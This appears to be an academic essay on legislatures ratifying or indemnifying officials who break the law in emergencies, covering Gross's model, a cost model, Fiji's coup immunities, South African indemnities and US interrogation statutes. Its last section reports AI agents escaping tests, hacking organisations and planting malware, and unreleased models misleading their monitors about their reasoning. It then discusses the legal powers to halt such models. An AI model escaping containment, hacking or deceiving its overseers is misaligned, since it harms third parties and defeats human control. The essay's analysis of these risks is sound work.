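Gross can reply that ratification need not deprive a victim of compensation, but McCardle's objection concerns dignity as well as money. A legislature can answer much of that objection through the form of relief it chooses. Congress did so when it repaid Captain Little and left the owner's judgment against him in place, whereas the Irish Parliament's second indemnity act kept later victims from winning a judgment at all. McCardle's objection therefore does not rule out forgiving officials, but it is a strong reason to do so without disturbing court decisions.

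### Does the model assume that only total welfare matters?

McCardle also accuses Gross of assuming utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one producing the most well-being overall. Gross does say the obvious question is how to achieve the greatest good for the greatest number. McCardle finds the same assumption in Posner and Vermeule, who would choose the mix of liberty and security that maximises the welfare of the whole population.

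He gives several reasons for doubting this approach. Some philosophers treat a person's rights as limits on what others may do to her, whatever the benefit. Liberty and security may have no common measure for weighing them against each other. More of one does not always mean less of the other, since protecting liberty can improve security by keeping up morale. A calculation of total welfare also ignores who bears the burden, and in an emergency a minority often bears it for the safety of everyone else.

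These are good objections to Posner and Vermeule, but they apply only partly to Gross. He added the tragic question because he thought a calculation of costs and benefits could not settle whether an act was wrong. Citizens deciding whether to ratify may reject torture on any moral ground. The objections do apply to the first stage, where the official decides what to do, because someone who believes that torture is always forbidden would not agree that torturing the prisoner is the right answer to the obvious question. Gross could meet them by replacing the greatest good with a narrower test, such as whether the act was the least harmful way to prevent a catastrophe. That test would still permit some violations of rights, but officials could no longer justify them by adding up small benefits to many people.

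McCardle proposes a rival model in which the executive may act against a statute if a court finds that the action was consistent with fundamental constitutional principles. This would give victims a final answer from a judge and protect them better from a hostile majority. It would also revive Lord Camden's argument about the grain embargo, since an official who hoped to persuade a judge that those principles made his action lawful would have little reason to admit breaking the law.

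### Is this Carl Schmitt's theory with a confession added?

Carl Schmitt was a German legal theorist of the 1920s and 1930s who came to support the Nazis. He held that legal rules presuppose a normal situation and cannot govern a true emergency. As Dyzenhaus explains, Schmitt concluded that the sovereign is whoever decides that an emergency exists and what to do about it, and that no law constrains that decision. Schmitt thought only the executive could act decisively enough to fill this role.

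Gross agrees with Schmitt that general rules will sometimes fail, because nobody can list every possible disaster in advance. He notes that even philosophers who believe firmly in rights allow exceptions for catastrophes. Charles Fried, for example, thought it would be fanatical to refuse to kill one innocent person if that would save a whole nation. But Gross rejects Schmitt's conclusion that the sovereign's decision is final. In Gross's model, the official decides only what to do, and others decide later whether to punish him.

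Dyzenhaus doubts that this difference is enough. In *The compulsion of legality* (2009), he credits Gross with trying to use Schmitt's insight to benefit liberal democracy, by arguing that illegal action in a catastrophe can strengthen the rule of law. But he warns that a society that does not commit itself to governing through law in an emergency must accept either that law becomes a veneer over the power of a political elite or that nothing in law ultimately constrains the sovereign.

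Gross's answer to the comparison with Schmitt depends on the later judgment taking place. An official who controls the police, the courts and the next election can postpone it indefinitely. So can one whose emergency never ends, and Israel has been in a declared state of emergency since 1948. Gross partly concedes the point when he says that no model of emergency powers is likely to help a people who do not already value liberty. The model therefore survives the comparison, but only for short emergencies in countries where officials can expect to lose power.

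In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009), the political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar rejects the sharp division that Gross and Schmitt both assume between normal times, when rules apply, and exceptional times, when they do not. She argues that the same values matter in both, although an emergency may change how much weight each should have. Her criticism is awkward for Gross, who spent much of his article arguing that governments cannot keep emergencies separate from normal life. He admits that his own model relies on that separation, but argues that it does so less often, because officials who must break the law to use emergency powers will use them less.

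Officials who get away with breaking the law may also do it again. Gross quotes Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in a 1928 dissent that crime is contagious and that a government that breaks the law teaches its citizens to do the same. On this view it is safer to stretch the law, because a later legislature can repeal an emergency statute more easily than it can end a habit of lawlessness. Gross replies that an official who confesses to breaking a rule acknowledges that the rule still binds him, whereas a government that legalises whatever it wants teaches people that the law will permit anything. Both predictions are plausible, and deciding between them would require evidence of how officials behaved after earlier governments had broken the law and been forgiven.

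## Does the prospect of ratification discipline officials or encourage overreach?

Gross expected officials to hesitate because they could not count on forgiveness, while Dyzenhaus predicted that they would learn to count on it. Both may be right, Gross about legislatures that forgive unpredictably and Dyzenhaus about those that forgive routinely.

### A simple model

An official who breaks the law and reports it suffers a loss, D, from disclosure and inquiry, whether or not the legislature ratifies the act. If it refuses, he suffers a further loss, L, such as damages, prison or the end of his career. If r is the chance of ratification, his expected loss is (1 − r)L + D. He will act if acting is worth more to him than that.

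The table sets L at 100 and D at 5. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities.

| Legislature | Chance of ratifying a justified act | Chance of ratifying an unjustified act | Expected cost of a justified act | Expected cost of an unjustified act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 0.9 | 0.2 | 15 | 85 |
| Forgives nearly everyone | 0.95 | 0.95 | 10 | 10 |
| Forgives hardly anyone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 95 | 95 |

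Suppose acting is worth 50 to the official, whether from duty or ambition. Under the discerning legislature he does what the emergency requires and stops there. Under the forgiving one he also overreaches, and under the unforgiving one he does nothing, even when people will die as a result. Discipline therefore depends less on how often the legislature forgives than on whether it can tell a justified act from an unjustified one. Pfander and Hunt found that Congress routinely repaid early American officers, but this does not by itself show that those officers felt free to overreach, because Congress may have been repaying the deserving ones.

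The gap between the two costs is L, the official's possible loss, multiplied by the difference between the two chances of ratification. The gap does not depend on D, the burden of the inquiry, so a longer and more painful inquiry discourages good and bad acts equally unless it also helps the legislature judge better. Reducing L narrows the gap. If immunity from lawsuits cuts L from 100 to 10, even the discerning legislature imposes costs of only 6 for a good act and 13 for a bad one, and an official who values acting at 50 will overreach.

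Officials can also conceal what they did. Suppose a concealed act comes to light half the time, and the official then loses 100 with no chance of forgiveness. His expected loss from concealment is 50. An official with a good case would still rather confess, because he expects to lose only 15 that way, but one who has overreached expects to lose 85 by confessing and would rather hide the act. A discerning legislature therefore does much less good if nobody investigates the acts that officials don't report.

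The model also assumes that officials know which kind of act they are committing. A zealot who is sure he is saving the country will expect the legislature to agree, so the threat of refusal will hardly deter him.

### What do published models add?

Political scientists have modelled the same problem more carefully, though mostly with voters or courts as the judges. In *Leadership and Pandering* (2001), Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts studied an executive who knows more than voters about which policy will work. The executive may ignore that knowledge and do what is popular if voters are unlikely to learn the result before the next election. This suggests that a ratification vote held before the results are known rewards whatever looked right at the time.

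Justin Fox and Matthew Stephenson, in *Judicial Review as a Response to Political Posturing* (2011), modelled leaders who adopt bold but unwise policies to look decisive. A court that strikes down such a policy can make the posturing worse by rescuing the leader from the consequences, or discourage it by alerting voters that the policy was unjustified. An act of indemnity can likewise rescue an official from the consequences of overreach, but the public learns something from it only if the legislature has investigated and reports its findings. The British indemnity of 1818 protected officials without giving the public this information.

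*Complementary Constraints* (2010), by Jide Nzelibe and Stephenson, comes closer to the choice an official faces. In its model, a president may act alone or ask Congress first. Voters reward him more for success and punish him more for failure if he acts alone, so a president who doubts his own case has a reason to share responsibility with Congress. This account of unilateral action is more hopeful than Dyzenhaus's, but it depends on voters punishing failure and the president caring about the next election. It also concerns acting without Congress, which is often lawful. None of the three models includes an official who has committed a crime and is asking to be spared punishment.

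### What stops a legislature from telling the two apart?

Party loyalty can lead even a discerning legislature to forgive an official from the majority's party, or refuse to forgive an opponent, whatever he did. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between pairs of hypothetical candidates, some of whom had taken undemocratic positions, such as ignoring court rulings. Candidates who took such a position lost 11.7 per cent of the vote on average, but only about 3.5 per cent when the candidates' parties and policies differed as much as they do in real American elections. Legislators who answer to these voters therefore risk losing few votes by excusing an ally.

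Loyalty has limits all the same, as Sherman and Trumbull showed when they refused to declare all of Lincoln's acts legal.

Judging officials by results is a subtler problem. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate the quality of the thinking behind medical decisions and gambles described to them, including a risky heart operation. The students rated the same decision more highly when it had turned out well, although they knew everything the decision-maker had known. The experiment suggests that Jefferson's rule, to judge an officer by what he knew at the time, is hard to follow even when the people judging have no political interest in the answer.

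In the model, suppose the legislature ratifies 95 per cent of acts that seem necessary in hindsight and 10 per cent of those that don't, and that 60 per cent of justified acts and 40 per cent of unjustified ones seem necessary in hindsight. The chance of ratification is then 0.61 for justified acts and 0.44 for unjustified ones, and the expected costs are 44 and 61. The gap in expected cost has shrunk from 70 to 17. Officials whose acts were justified now face a serious risk of punishment for bad luck, while those whose acts were unjustified have a fair chance of escaping it.

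Disaster prevention is especially hard to recognize, because when it succeeds there is no disaster to see. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county results in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness. The president's party gained votes where relief spending rose. Voters did not detectably reward preparedness spending, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of later damage.

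Voters' gratitude for disaster relief can last for years. In *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (2011), Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller found that the German government's response to the 2002 Elbe flood raised the ruling party's vote by about seven percentage points in the affected areas, and that a quarter of this gain remained at the following election.

Voters do, however, pay some attention to what politicians do as well as to the weather. In *Make It Rain?* (2011), John Gasper and Andrew Reeves found that voters punished presidents who turned down a governor's request for disaster aid. All the spending in these studies was lawful, so they do not show how voters would treat an official who broke the law to prevent a flood, but they give him reason to worry. If he succeeds, the public sees a broken law and no flood, and an official who waited for the flood and then handed out money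 may do better at the polls.

Secrecy directly affects the legislature's judgment, as it did when Congress ratified the exclusion of Japanese Americans. An official who controls the evidence can make an unjustified act look justified. But he may also have a real reason to keep it secret, and a legislature that insists on seeing the evidence will then deny approval to some officials who deserved it.

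### Do officials who turn out to be right escape punishment?

In *The Political Risks (If Any) of Breaking the Law* (2012), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that officials face very little political penalty for illegality in itself. He proposed that voters, the press and other politicians respond mainly to whether they like a policy and whether it worked. On this account, officials who break the law are punished lightly or not at all if the policy turns out well, and if they are punished for a bad policy, the illegality adds little to the punishment.

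Gavin Newsom's career fits the claim. As mayor of San Francisco in 2004, he ordered officials to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples, although California law forbade it. The state's highest court ruled that he had exceeded his authority, and it voided about 4,000 marriages. San Francisco re-elected him by a large margin in 2007, and he later became governor.

If Schauer is right, the gap between justified and unjustified acts remains but depends on results and popularity. Officials then have a reason to consider carefully whether a policy will work, but much less reason to ask whether they could have achieved the same thing legally, the question Jefferson put first when he discussed buying the Floridas. People the public dislikes also get no protection, since hurting them may be popular.

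Schauer relied on examples, which can't easily show what would have happened to the same politician had he obeyed the law. Reeves and Jon Rogowski found some evidence against his claim in *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* (2018). In their survey experiments, Americans thought less of a president who achieved a policy by acting alone than of one who achieved it through legislation, even when they liked the policy. But the penalty was for acting alone, not for breaking the law, and survey answers have no consequences for the respondents. Schauer's claim also concerns political punishment. Captain Little lost in court regardless of public opinion, which is one reason the older system of personal liability could restrain officers when political pressure did not.

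### Fiji's coups and the immunity that followed them

Fiji has repeatedly granted immunity to people who seized power unlawfully, and critics blame these immunities for later coups. Lieutenant Colonel Sitiveni Rabuka led two coups in 1987. Armed nationalists under George Speight overthrew an elected government in 2000, and the head of the military, Commodore Frank Bainimarama, overthrew another in 2006. The constitutions of 1990 and 1997 granted immunities. The 2013 constitution kept those and added a new one for Bainimarama's government.

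Fiji's immunities barely count as ratification, because the officials who benefited in effect granted them to themselves. The immunities also covered a coup, which is very different from an illegal grain embargo. According to International IDEA, an organisation that advises on constitutions, the officials who wrote the 2013 constitution had come to power by a coup and never put the text to the people or their representatives.

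The immunity provisions were generous. The main clause, reproduced in fijivillage's *Immunity provisions retained in Constitution Amendment Bill* (2026), irrevocably gives ministers, soldiers, police, judges and public servants "absolute and unconditional immunity" for taking part in the government from 5 December 2006 until an elected parliament first sat. The immunity does not cover a long list of offences, identified by their section numbers in the criminal code. The list includes rape, theft and abuse of office, but not murder, manslaughter or assault. Other clauses forbid courts to hear challenges, rule out compensation from the state and declare that nobody may ever amend the immunities.

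In October 2026 Rabuka, now prime minister, introduced a bill to replace most of the constitution. Naimatau (2026) reported in *2013 immunity clauses retained in Constitution Bill* that the bill kept the immunity almost word for word. It also kept the formula for the closing date, which would now refer to the first parliament elected under the *new* constitution. Read literally, the bill would protect officials for things they had not yet done. Deputy Prime Minister Manoa Kamikamica called this a drafting mistake and said the government would correct it.

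Even Fiji's military opposes immunity. Its commander, Major General Jone Kalouniwai, told a parliamentary committee that each coup had overturned the law and then "rewrote the law, so that the breaking became legitimate". In his view, this produced a cycle of instability, intervention, immunity and weaker accountability (Rabonu, *Military warns of permanent immunity*, 2026). The lawyer Gavin O'Driscoll told the committee that people considering another coup may believe they will receive immunity too (fijivillage, *Retaining immunity clause could encourage future wrongdoing*, 2026). Another critic, identified as Dr Bhim, asked Rabuka to list the acts for which he or his ministers needed protection (fijivillage, *Dr Bhim challenges Rabuka to seek pardon*, 2026), as Romilly had wanted British ministers to do in 1818.

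The government's main reason for keeping the clauses is legal. In August 2025 the Supreme Court of Fiji advised that Parliament and the voters could amend the constitution by smaller majorities than its text required. *Supreme Court advises 2013 Constitution can be amended* (Narayan, 2025) explained that the court excluded the immunities from that advice for the sake of stability. Rabuka said in October that the drafters had followed the court. In July he had backed removing the immunity, telling a reporter that it did not protect him and that he was "free anyway" (Fiji Sun, *PM backs immunity removal call*). In early November the same newspaper described him as again open to removing it.

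Kamikamica also defended the immunity on practical grounds, saying that without it lawsuits could reach former prime ministers, soldiers, judges and civil servants, and might destabilise the country. Roko Tupou Draunidalo, a party leader outside the government, argued that immunity had allowed revolutionary governments to hand over power through elections instead of fighting on. Both arguments appear in fijivillage's *Extending immunity until 2027 in Constitution Bill is a typo* (2026).

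Draunidalo's argument is better. Soldiers who expect prison have a strong reason to stay in power, and it may be worth letting them go free to get an elected government. But this only supports offering immunity to people who already hold power, and it has no bearing on whether their actions were justified. Kalouniwai answered that the bargain was made for the military's benefit and that the military now declines it. He can speak for the institution, but hardly for every retired officer and former minister whom the clause protects.

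The warning about repetition is plausible, but Fiji's history does not prove it. Speight pleaded guilty to treason in 2002 and stayed in prison until he was pardoned in 2024, yet his punishment did not stop Bainimarama's coup in 2006. Mahendra Chaudhry, the prime minister whom Speight overthrew, says that Bainimarama acted because the government was planning to release the plotters of 2000. Chaudhry later served in Bainimarama's cabinet, so he has an interest in that account. If it is even partly true, the 2006 coup was at least partly a reaction against forgiving the earlier one.

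Bainimarama commanded the army and could expect to write his own immunity, while Speight had no such command and had to depend on other people's promises. In the model's terms, the chance of ratification depended on who won, so such a system rewards plotters who are strong enough to hold the power they seize.

The military wants a Truth, Accountability and Reconciliation Commission in place of the coup immunity. It would protect only people who disclosed everything and were not guilty of the gravest crimes (Rabonu, 2026, *Military ready to surrender coup immunity*). Unlike the present clauses, this would reward confession. Rabuka planned a final parliamentary vote for the first four days of December 2026 (Naimatau, 2026, *Constitution Bill report delayed, vote set for December*). With two-thirds support the bill would go to a referendum, but two parties in his own coalition had refused to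 back it as it stood.

### South Africa in 1961 and 1977

On 21 March 1960, South African police fired on a crowd at Sharpeville that was protesting against the laws requiring black people to carry passes. The official death toll was 69. Survivors and relatives began to claim damages, but Parliament blocked their claims with the Indemnity Act of 1961, which applied retroactively from the day of the shooting. The Act protected the government and its officers for acts done in good faith to prevent or suppress disorder.

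Parliament did much the same after 16 June 1976, when police in Soweto shot at schoolchildren protesting against compulsory lessons in Afrikaans. The protests spread across the country, and an official commission later attributed 451 deaths to the police. The Indemnity Act of 1977 applied retroactively from the first day of the uprising. Like the British act of 1920, it presumed that officers had acted in good faith unless the claimant proved otherwise.

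By 1977 a police officer could reasonably have concluded that Parliament would protect him after any large disturbance. The violence grew worse in the 1980s, and from 1985 the government's emergency regulations promised immunity in advance, so officers no longer had to wait for a statute. One would predict this sequence from Dicey's observation about expected indemnities.

But the two acts explain little of the later violence. The government wanted its police to crush opposition, and it faced far more opposition in the 1980s. The acts are better evidence of what the government wanted than of how indemnity affects reluctant officers. Parliament also had no reason to distinguish justified force from overreach, because most of the victims were black and black South Africans could not vote for its members.

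After apartheid, South Africa tried something much closer to the discerning legislature in the table. A 1995 law allowed a committee of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission to grant amnesty for politically motivated crimes, but only to applicants who disclosed everything relevant. The committee examined applicants individually and could weigh whether an act was out of proportion to its aim. It received 7,112 applications, granted 849 and refused 5,392. Many of the refusals went to prisoners whose crimes had no political purpose, so the totals make the committee look stricter with officials than it was.

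Confession is worth the risk only if concealment carries a real penalty. South Africa's scheme was weak on this point because prosecutors brought very few cases against those who stayed away, and most of the senior figures who risked staying silent escaped prosecution.

### Protection without an admission

In June 2006 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that a basic standard of the Geneva Conventions protected prisoners suspected of belonging to al-Qaeda. American law made violations of that standard a crime, so Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) interrogators who had used waterboarding and prolonged sleep deprivation now had reason to fear prosecution.

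Congress protected them that October in the Military Commissions Act. It narrowed the crime and backdated the change to 1997. It also extended a defence back to September 11, 2001, for interrogators who had not known that officially approved methods were unlawful, if a person of ordinary sense would not have known either. The act barred foreign prisoners held as enemy combatants from suing over their treatment.

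President George W. Bush acknowledged the secret programme in September and asked Congress to protect the people who ran it, but he admitted no wrongdoing and insisted that the United States did not torture. Loevy writes in *Emergencies in Public Law* that the administration talked of sweeping war powers but was privately unsure of them, and so urgently sought assurances from Congress. She thinks it wanted a solid criminal defence for its officials, but cared more about securing the methods it could use in future.

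In 2006 Congress also knew too little to tell which interrogators had exceeded their instructions or which prisoners were held by mistake. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2014 that the CIA had given Congress inaccurate accounts of how brutal the interrogations were and how well they worked. It found that at least 26 of the 119 known prisoners should not have been in the programme.

The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 protected telephone companies that had helped the National Security Agency intercept communications after September 11 without the court orders required by a 1978 statute. Customers had filed about forty lawsuits. The new act required courts to dismiss a suit if the Attorney General certified that the company had received written assurance that the programme was lawful and authorised by the President. Judges could check whether substantial evidence supported the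 certification. They did not have to decide whether the surveillance itself had been legal, and Congress did not decide that either. Senator Arlen Specter complained that most members had never been briefed on the programme.

The act's supporters openly wanted to influence future behaviour. The Senate Intelligence Committee had argued that companies which acted in good faith would be reluctant to help again if they had to defend themselves in court. This is a reasonable concern, since a government sometimes needs private help quickly and a company cannot easily verify what officials tell it. But companies also restrain officials by refusing doubtful requests. One telephone company, Qwest, had refused to take part without court approval, and the 2008 act rewarded companies that had taken part without asking for it.

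Neither statute required officials to describe a breach or Congress to say that there had been one. That removed what Jefferson valued in ratification, a clearer marking of the line the official had crossed.

The later record is mixed. In July 2007 Bush issued an order, based partly on the new act, that let the CIA continue with a narrower set of methods, and the agency used sleep deprivation on another prisoner that year. President Barack Obama ended the programme in January 2009, and in 2015 Congress restricted interrogators to methods in the army's manual. So an indemnity without an admission first helped a milder version of the practice to continue, then did not prevent its abolition, and mattered less than a change of president. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the government was collecting the telephone records of millions of Americans, which a federal appeals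 court later held that no statute authorised. But the collection had begun years before the 2008 act, so the act cannot have caused it.

### Do amnesties lead to more abuse?

Researchers have compared countries to see whether amnesties or prosecutions affect later human rights abuses. *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries* (Hunjoon Kim and Kathryn Sikkink, 2010) covers 100 countries that had recently become democratic, ended a civil war or gained independence. Between 1980 and 2004, those that prosecuted officials for abuses had less torture, killing and political imprisonment afterwards than those that did not. Prosecutions in neighbouring countries were also associated with less repression.

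*The Justice Balance*, by Tricia Olsen, Leigh Payne and Andrew Reiter, found a more complicated pattern the same year. Neither trials nor amnesties alone made a reliable difference, but countries that used both did better, with or without a truth commission. This fits the model fairly well, because a country that forgives some people and tries others may be distinguishing between cases. Such a country may also simply be stable enough to hold trials.

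Geoff Dancy studied amnesties during and after civil wars in *Deals with the Devil?* (2018). He found that they helped secure peace when governments granted them after the fighting had ended, and that they worked better as part of a peace agreement. Amnesties that covered serious human rights violations had no visible effect on peace. This weakens the usual excuse for forgiving atrocities, that it helps bring peace, though he measured renewed fighting and not whether soldiers kept abusing people.

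None of these studies isolates the effect of indemnity on overreach. Most of the amnesties covered rebels, or the agents of a fallen regime, for years of violence. Very few resemble a vote on one official's conduct in one emergency. Governments also choose when to grant amnesties. A new democracy with a powerful army is more likely both to offer an amnesty and to suffer further abuse, and statistical controls can only partly separate the army's influence from the amnesty's. Human rights scores describe a whole country in a given year, and would not reflect an illegal search, an unauthorised purchase or even a few dozen wrongful arrests.

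If officials' expectations of a legislature affect whether they restrain themselves, the effect begins before any statute exists. Officials in a country that has never passed an indemnity may be sure they would get one. Nobody has a list of requests that legislatures refused or of governments that decided not to ask, as Walpole's did after 1722, much less of illegal acts that officials considered and rejected.

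Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt studied the rival approach of granting emergency powers in advance in *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022). They found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency, and they suspect that governments use the powers for other purposes. This somewhat supports Gross's distrust of accommodation, but it does not show that his own model would do better, because they did not compare emergency powers with illegal action that a legislature later forgave.

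The cleanest test of expected forgiveness is a laboratory experiment on taxes. In *Amazing Grace* (1990), James Alm, Michael McKee and William Beck had volunteers earn income, decide how much to report, and pay a penalty if an audit caught them underreporting. The volunteers reported less after an amnesty, apparently because they now thought another might come. Stricter enforcement after the amnesty offset the decline. The volunteers were playing for small sums and their cheating could not save lives, whereas a minister might break the law to relieve a famine. But he too can judge his chances of forgiveness by how earlier lawbreakers were treated.

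## When would an official have to break the law to stop an AI catastrophe?

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) had left a test environment and hacked three organisations. OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents a week earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). In August, OpenAI and a British government safety laboratory reported further escapes on the same day. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes one agent that had faked identities to plant malware and another that had broken into a real website.

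In November, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and have found them difficult or impossible to control in internal tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some of these models hide their reasoning or give the people monitoring them a misleading version of it. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Mills's sources are anonymous, and none of the escapes caused a catastrophe. But the models that most worry insiders are unreleased, and laws about dangerous products often apply only once a product is on sale.

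An official needs emergency powers only if the company cannot or will not cooperate. A company can legally stop its own training run, switch off its computers and hand over its model. The White House has relied on this kind of cooperation. In September 2026 it announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an industry accord, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The hard case is when a company refuses because it thinks the official is wrong or fears losing its lead to a competitor, while its model is attacking other systems or seems about to.

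### Stopping a training run

No federal statute expressly allows an official to order a company to stop training a model. The closest is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I lets the President make businesses put government contracts ahead of other work, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. Title I also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The President could therefore try to stop a training run by ordering the company to give its computing time to a government project.

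The difficulty is the Act's purpose. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) argues that Congress wrote it to secure production and supply. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a model that threatened the power grid would be a proper concern. But an order that left the company's chips idle would supply nothing, so a court would be more likely to accept one that used them for defensive work, such as finding and fixing the flaws the model was exploiting. The criminal penalty for disobedience is also small for a large company, at most $10,000 or a year in prison for the person responsible, although the government can ask a court for an injunction.

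The Act is also due to expire on December 11, 2026. The U.S. Congress moved the date from September 30 in a stopgap funding law that the President signed in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress often renews the Act at the last moment. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the last forty years, the latest in October and November 2025.

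The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that a few of the Act's provisions do not expire. One protects people and companies from liability for obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. It works like an indemnity granted in advance, but it covers those who obey the order, not the official who gave it. Another lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies, which might otherwise violate antitrust law. Competitors could use such an agreement to pause together, but the government has to consult and follow a set procedure first, so it would need to prepare the agreement before the emergency.

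The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which President Trump used for his tariffs, has no expiry date. To use it, the President first declares an emergency under the National Emergencies Act, which grants no powers itself but lets him use powers in other statutes if he names them. He can declare an emergency in minutes, and the declaration lasts a year unless he renews it or Congress ends it. But the 1977 act requires a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and its main powers apply only to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

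These conditions fit a Chinese company's model much better than an American company's training run in Texas. The government might point to the American company's foreign shareholders, but the same argument would let the President regulate most large American companies. The argument is also less likely to succeed after the Supreme Court held in February that the statute does not authorize tariffs.

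A state governor may have a stronger claim than the President. California's Emergency Services Act allows the governor to declare an emergency when there is extreme peril to people or property, and lists cyberterrorism as an example. The governor may then commandeer private property and personnel if the state pays their reasonable value. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a California order might reach the executives who can stop work at a data centre in Texas, though it would have no force at the data centre itself. A 2025 California law also requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, but it does not let the state halt a training run.

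### Cutting power to a data centre

Federal law deals with this measure more directly if the model is attacking the electricity grid. Under a 2015 amendment to the Federal Power Act, the President can declare a grid security emergency when, for example, a malicious electronic attack threatens the equipment that keeps the grid working. The Secretary of Energy may then order utilities to take emergency measures, without notice if necessary, for up to fifteen days at a time. An order to disconnect the data centre running the attack would fit this wording well, although lawyers might argue over whether a machine can act maliciously. The power would not apply if the model were attacking only hospitals or banks.

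A state can have the equipment to shut down a dangerous AI model without the legal authority to use it for that purpose. A 2025 Texas law requires new large users of electricity, including data centres, to install equipment that can disconnect them from the grid during a severe power shortage. An official could use the same equipment to cut power to a dangerous model, but the law would not authorise it. Similarly, a fire code that many states and cities have adopted lets local fire officials disconnect a building's utilities to remove an immediate hazard. That would cover a burning server hall, but a fire chief who used the power against software would need a very broad reading of the code.

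Cutting the network connection might work better than cutting the power, because many data centres have their own generators. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close radio stations in any national emergency he proclaims. He can close wire communication facilities, which would include cables, only if he proclaims a war or the threat of one. A runaway American model would not meet that test unless the government could connect it with a foreign power. The section covers communications, so it would also be a poor basis for stopping computation inside a data centre.

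### Seizing model weights

It is unclear whether any law would let the President seize a company's model weights, the files that make up a trained model. The Defense Production Act of 1950 let the President requisition private property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets him freeze foreign property, but he can take ownership of it only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack. The Supreme Court's 1952 ruling against Truman's seizure of the steel mills makes it hard to claim that the President can seize a business without a statute. An older conscription law still lets the government take over a plant that refuses an order for military supplies, but stopping a company from using its own files is a different purpose.

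An investigator can ask a judge for a warrant, by telephone if necessary, to seize a model's weights as evidence of a crime or as a tool used to commit one. But the main federal hacking statute punishes people who access computers intentionally, so a company whose model escaped despite reasonable precautions may not have violated it. The warrant's wording would also matter, because if agents only copied the weights as evidence, the company could go on running the model.

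The common law may offer a defence in an immediate disaster. During a fire in San Francisco in 1849, the town's chief magistrate, John Geary, had a house blown up to stop the flames from spreading. Its owner sued him for the loss of the goods inside. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the California Supreme Court held that Geary was not liable, because the destruction was necessary and the fire would have consumed the house anyway. The case resembles Locke's example of the burning street, but Geary had a legal defence, so he did not need forgiveness.

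An official who erased weights to stop an attack already under way could use the same argument. The argument would be much weaker if the model had not yet done anything and the official relied on a forecast. Experts disagree about such forecasts, and a jury that accepted one would be excusing the destruction of property worth billions of dollars. A permanent seizure from a company suspected of no crime, with no attack in progress, would be plainly unlawful.

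### Disabling copies on other people's computers

The Federal Bureau of Investigation already deletes software from private computers without asking their owners. In 2021 it obtained a warrant to remove hackers' tools from hundreds of American computers that ran Microsoft's email software. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the bureau had deleted a Chinese hacking group's malware from more than 4,000 computers. Since a 2016 change to the federal rules, one judge can, in some hacking cases, issue a warrant for computers in many districts.

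A copy of a model that had installed itself by hacking would resemble this malware, so a warrant could probably cover it. A warrant would be harder to justify for a copy that someone had lawfully downloaded, because the owner would have committed no crime by keeping it. The owner could also object that the government was destroying property, and perhaps suppressing speech. If thousands of people held such copies, the government would need a new statute or would have to act without legal authority.

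An American warrant gives no authority over computers in another country. Congress has confirmed that the Secretary of Defense may conduct secret military operations in cyberspace, so a military operation against copies of the AI abroad might be lawful under American law but break the law of the country where the computers are. If the Central Intelligence Agency ran the operation covertly, the President would have to approve it in a written finding. In an emergency he may approve it orally, but someone must record the decision at the time and put it into a written finding within 48 hours.

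Congress has expressly forbidden the President to ratify a covert action himself by signing a finding after the action has happened. It wrote that rule in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which President Reagan signed a finding meant to cover an arms shipment that the CIA had already helped deliver.

### Detaining staff

Officials can arrest an engineer if they have probable cause to believe he committed a crime, but they ordinarily have to bring him before a judge within 48 hours. They can keep people from leaving a building while they search it under a warrant. They can also ask a judge to order the arrest of a witness whose testimony is needed in a criminal case and who might otherwise disappear.

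None of these powers lets officials detain engineers because they might restart a training run, or because only they know how to shut a model down. In 1971 Congress barred the federal government from detaining citizens except under an act of Congress. The same legislation repealed a 1950 law that had allowed the detention of suspected subversives, and many members had the wartime camps for Japanese Americans in mind. The Defense Production Act does not help, because its power to set priorities excludes employment contracts. The government could suspend habeas corpus only during a rebellion or invasion.

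Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, and the government could be tempted to hold them under immigration law instead. It would need grounds for deporting each person, and using deportation as a pretext for preventive detention would invite a court challenge. Of the five measures, preventive detention would most clearly require an official to break the law.

### What could the European Commission or a British minister do?

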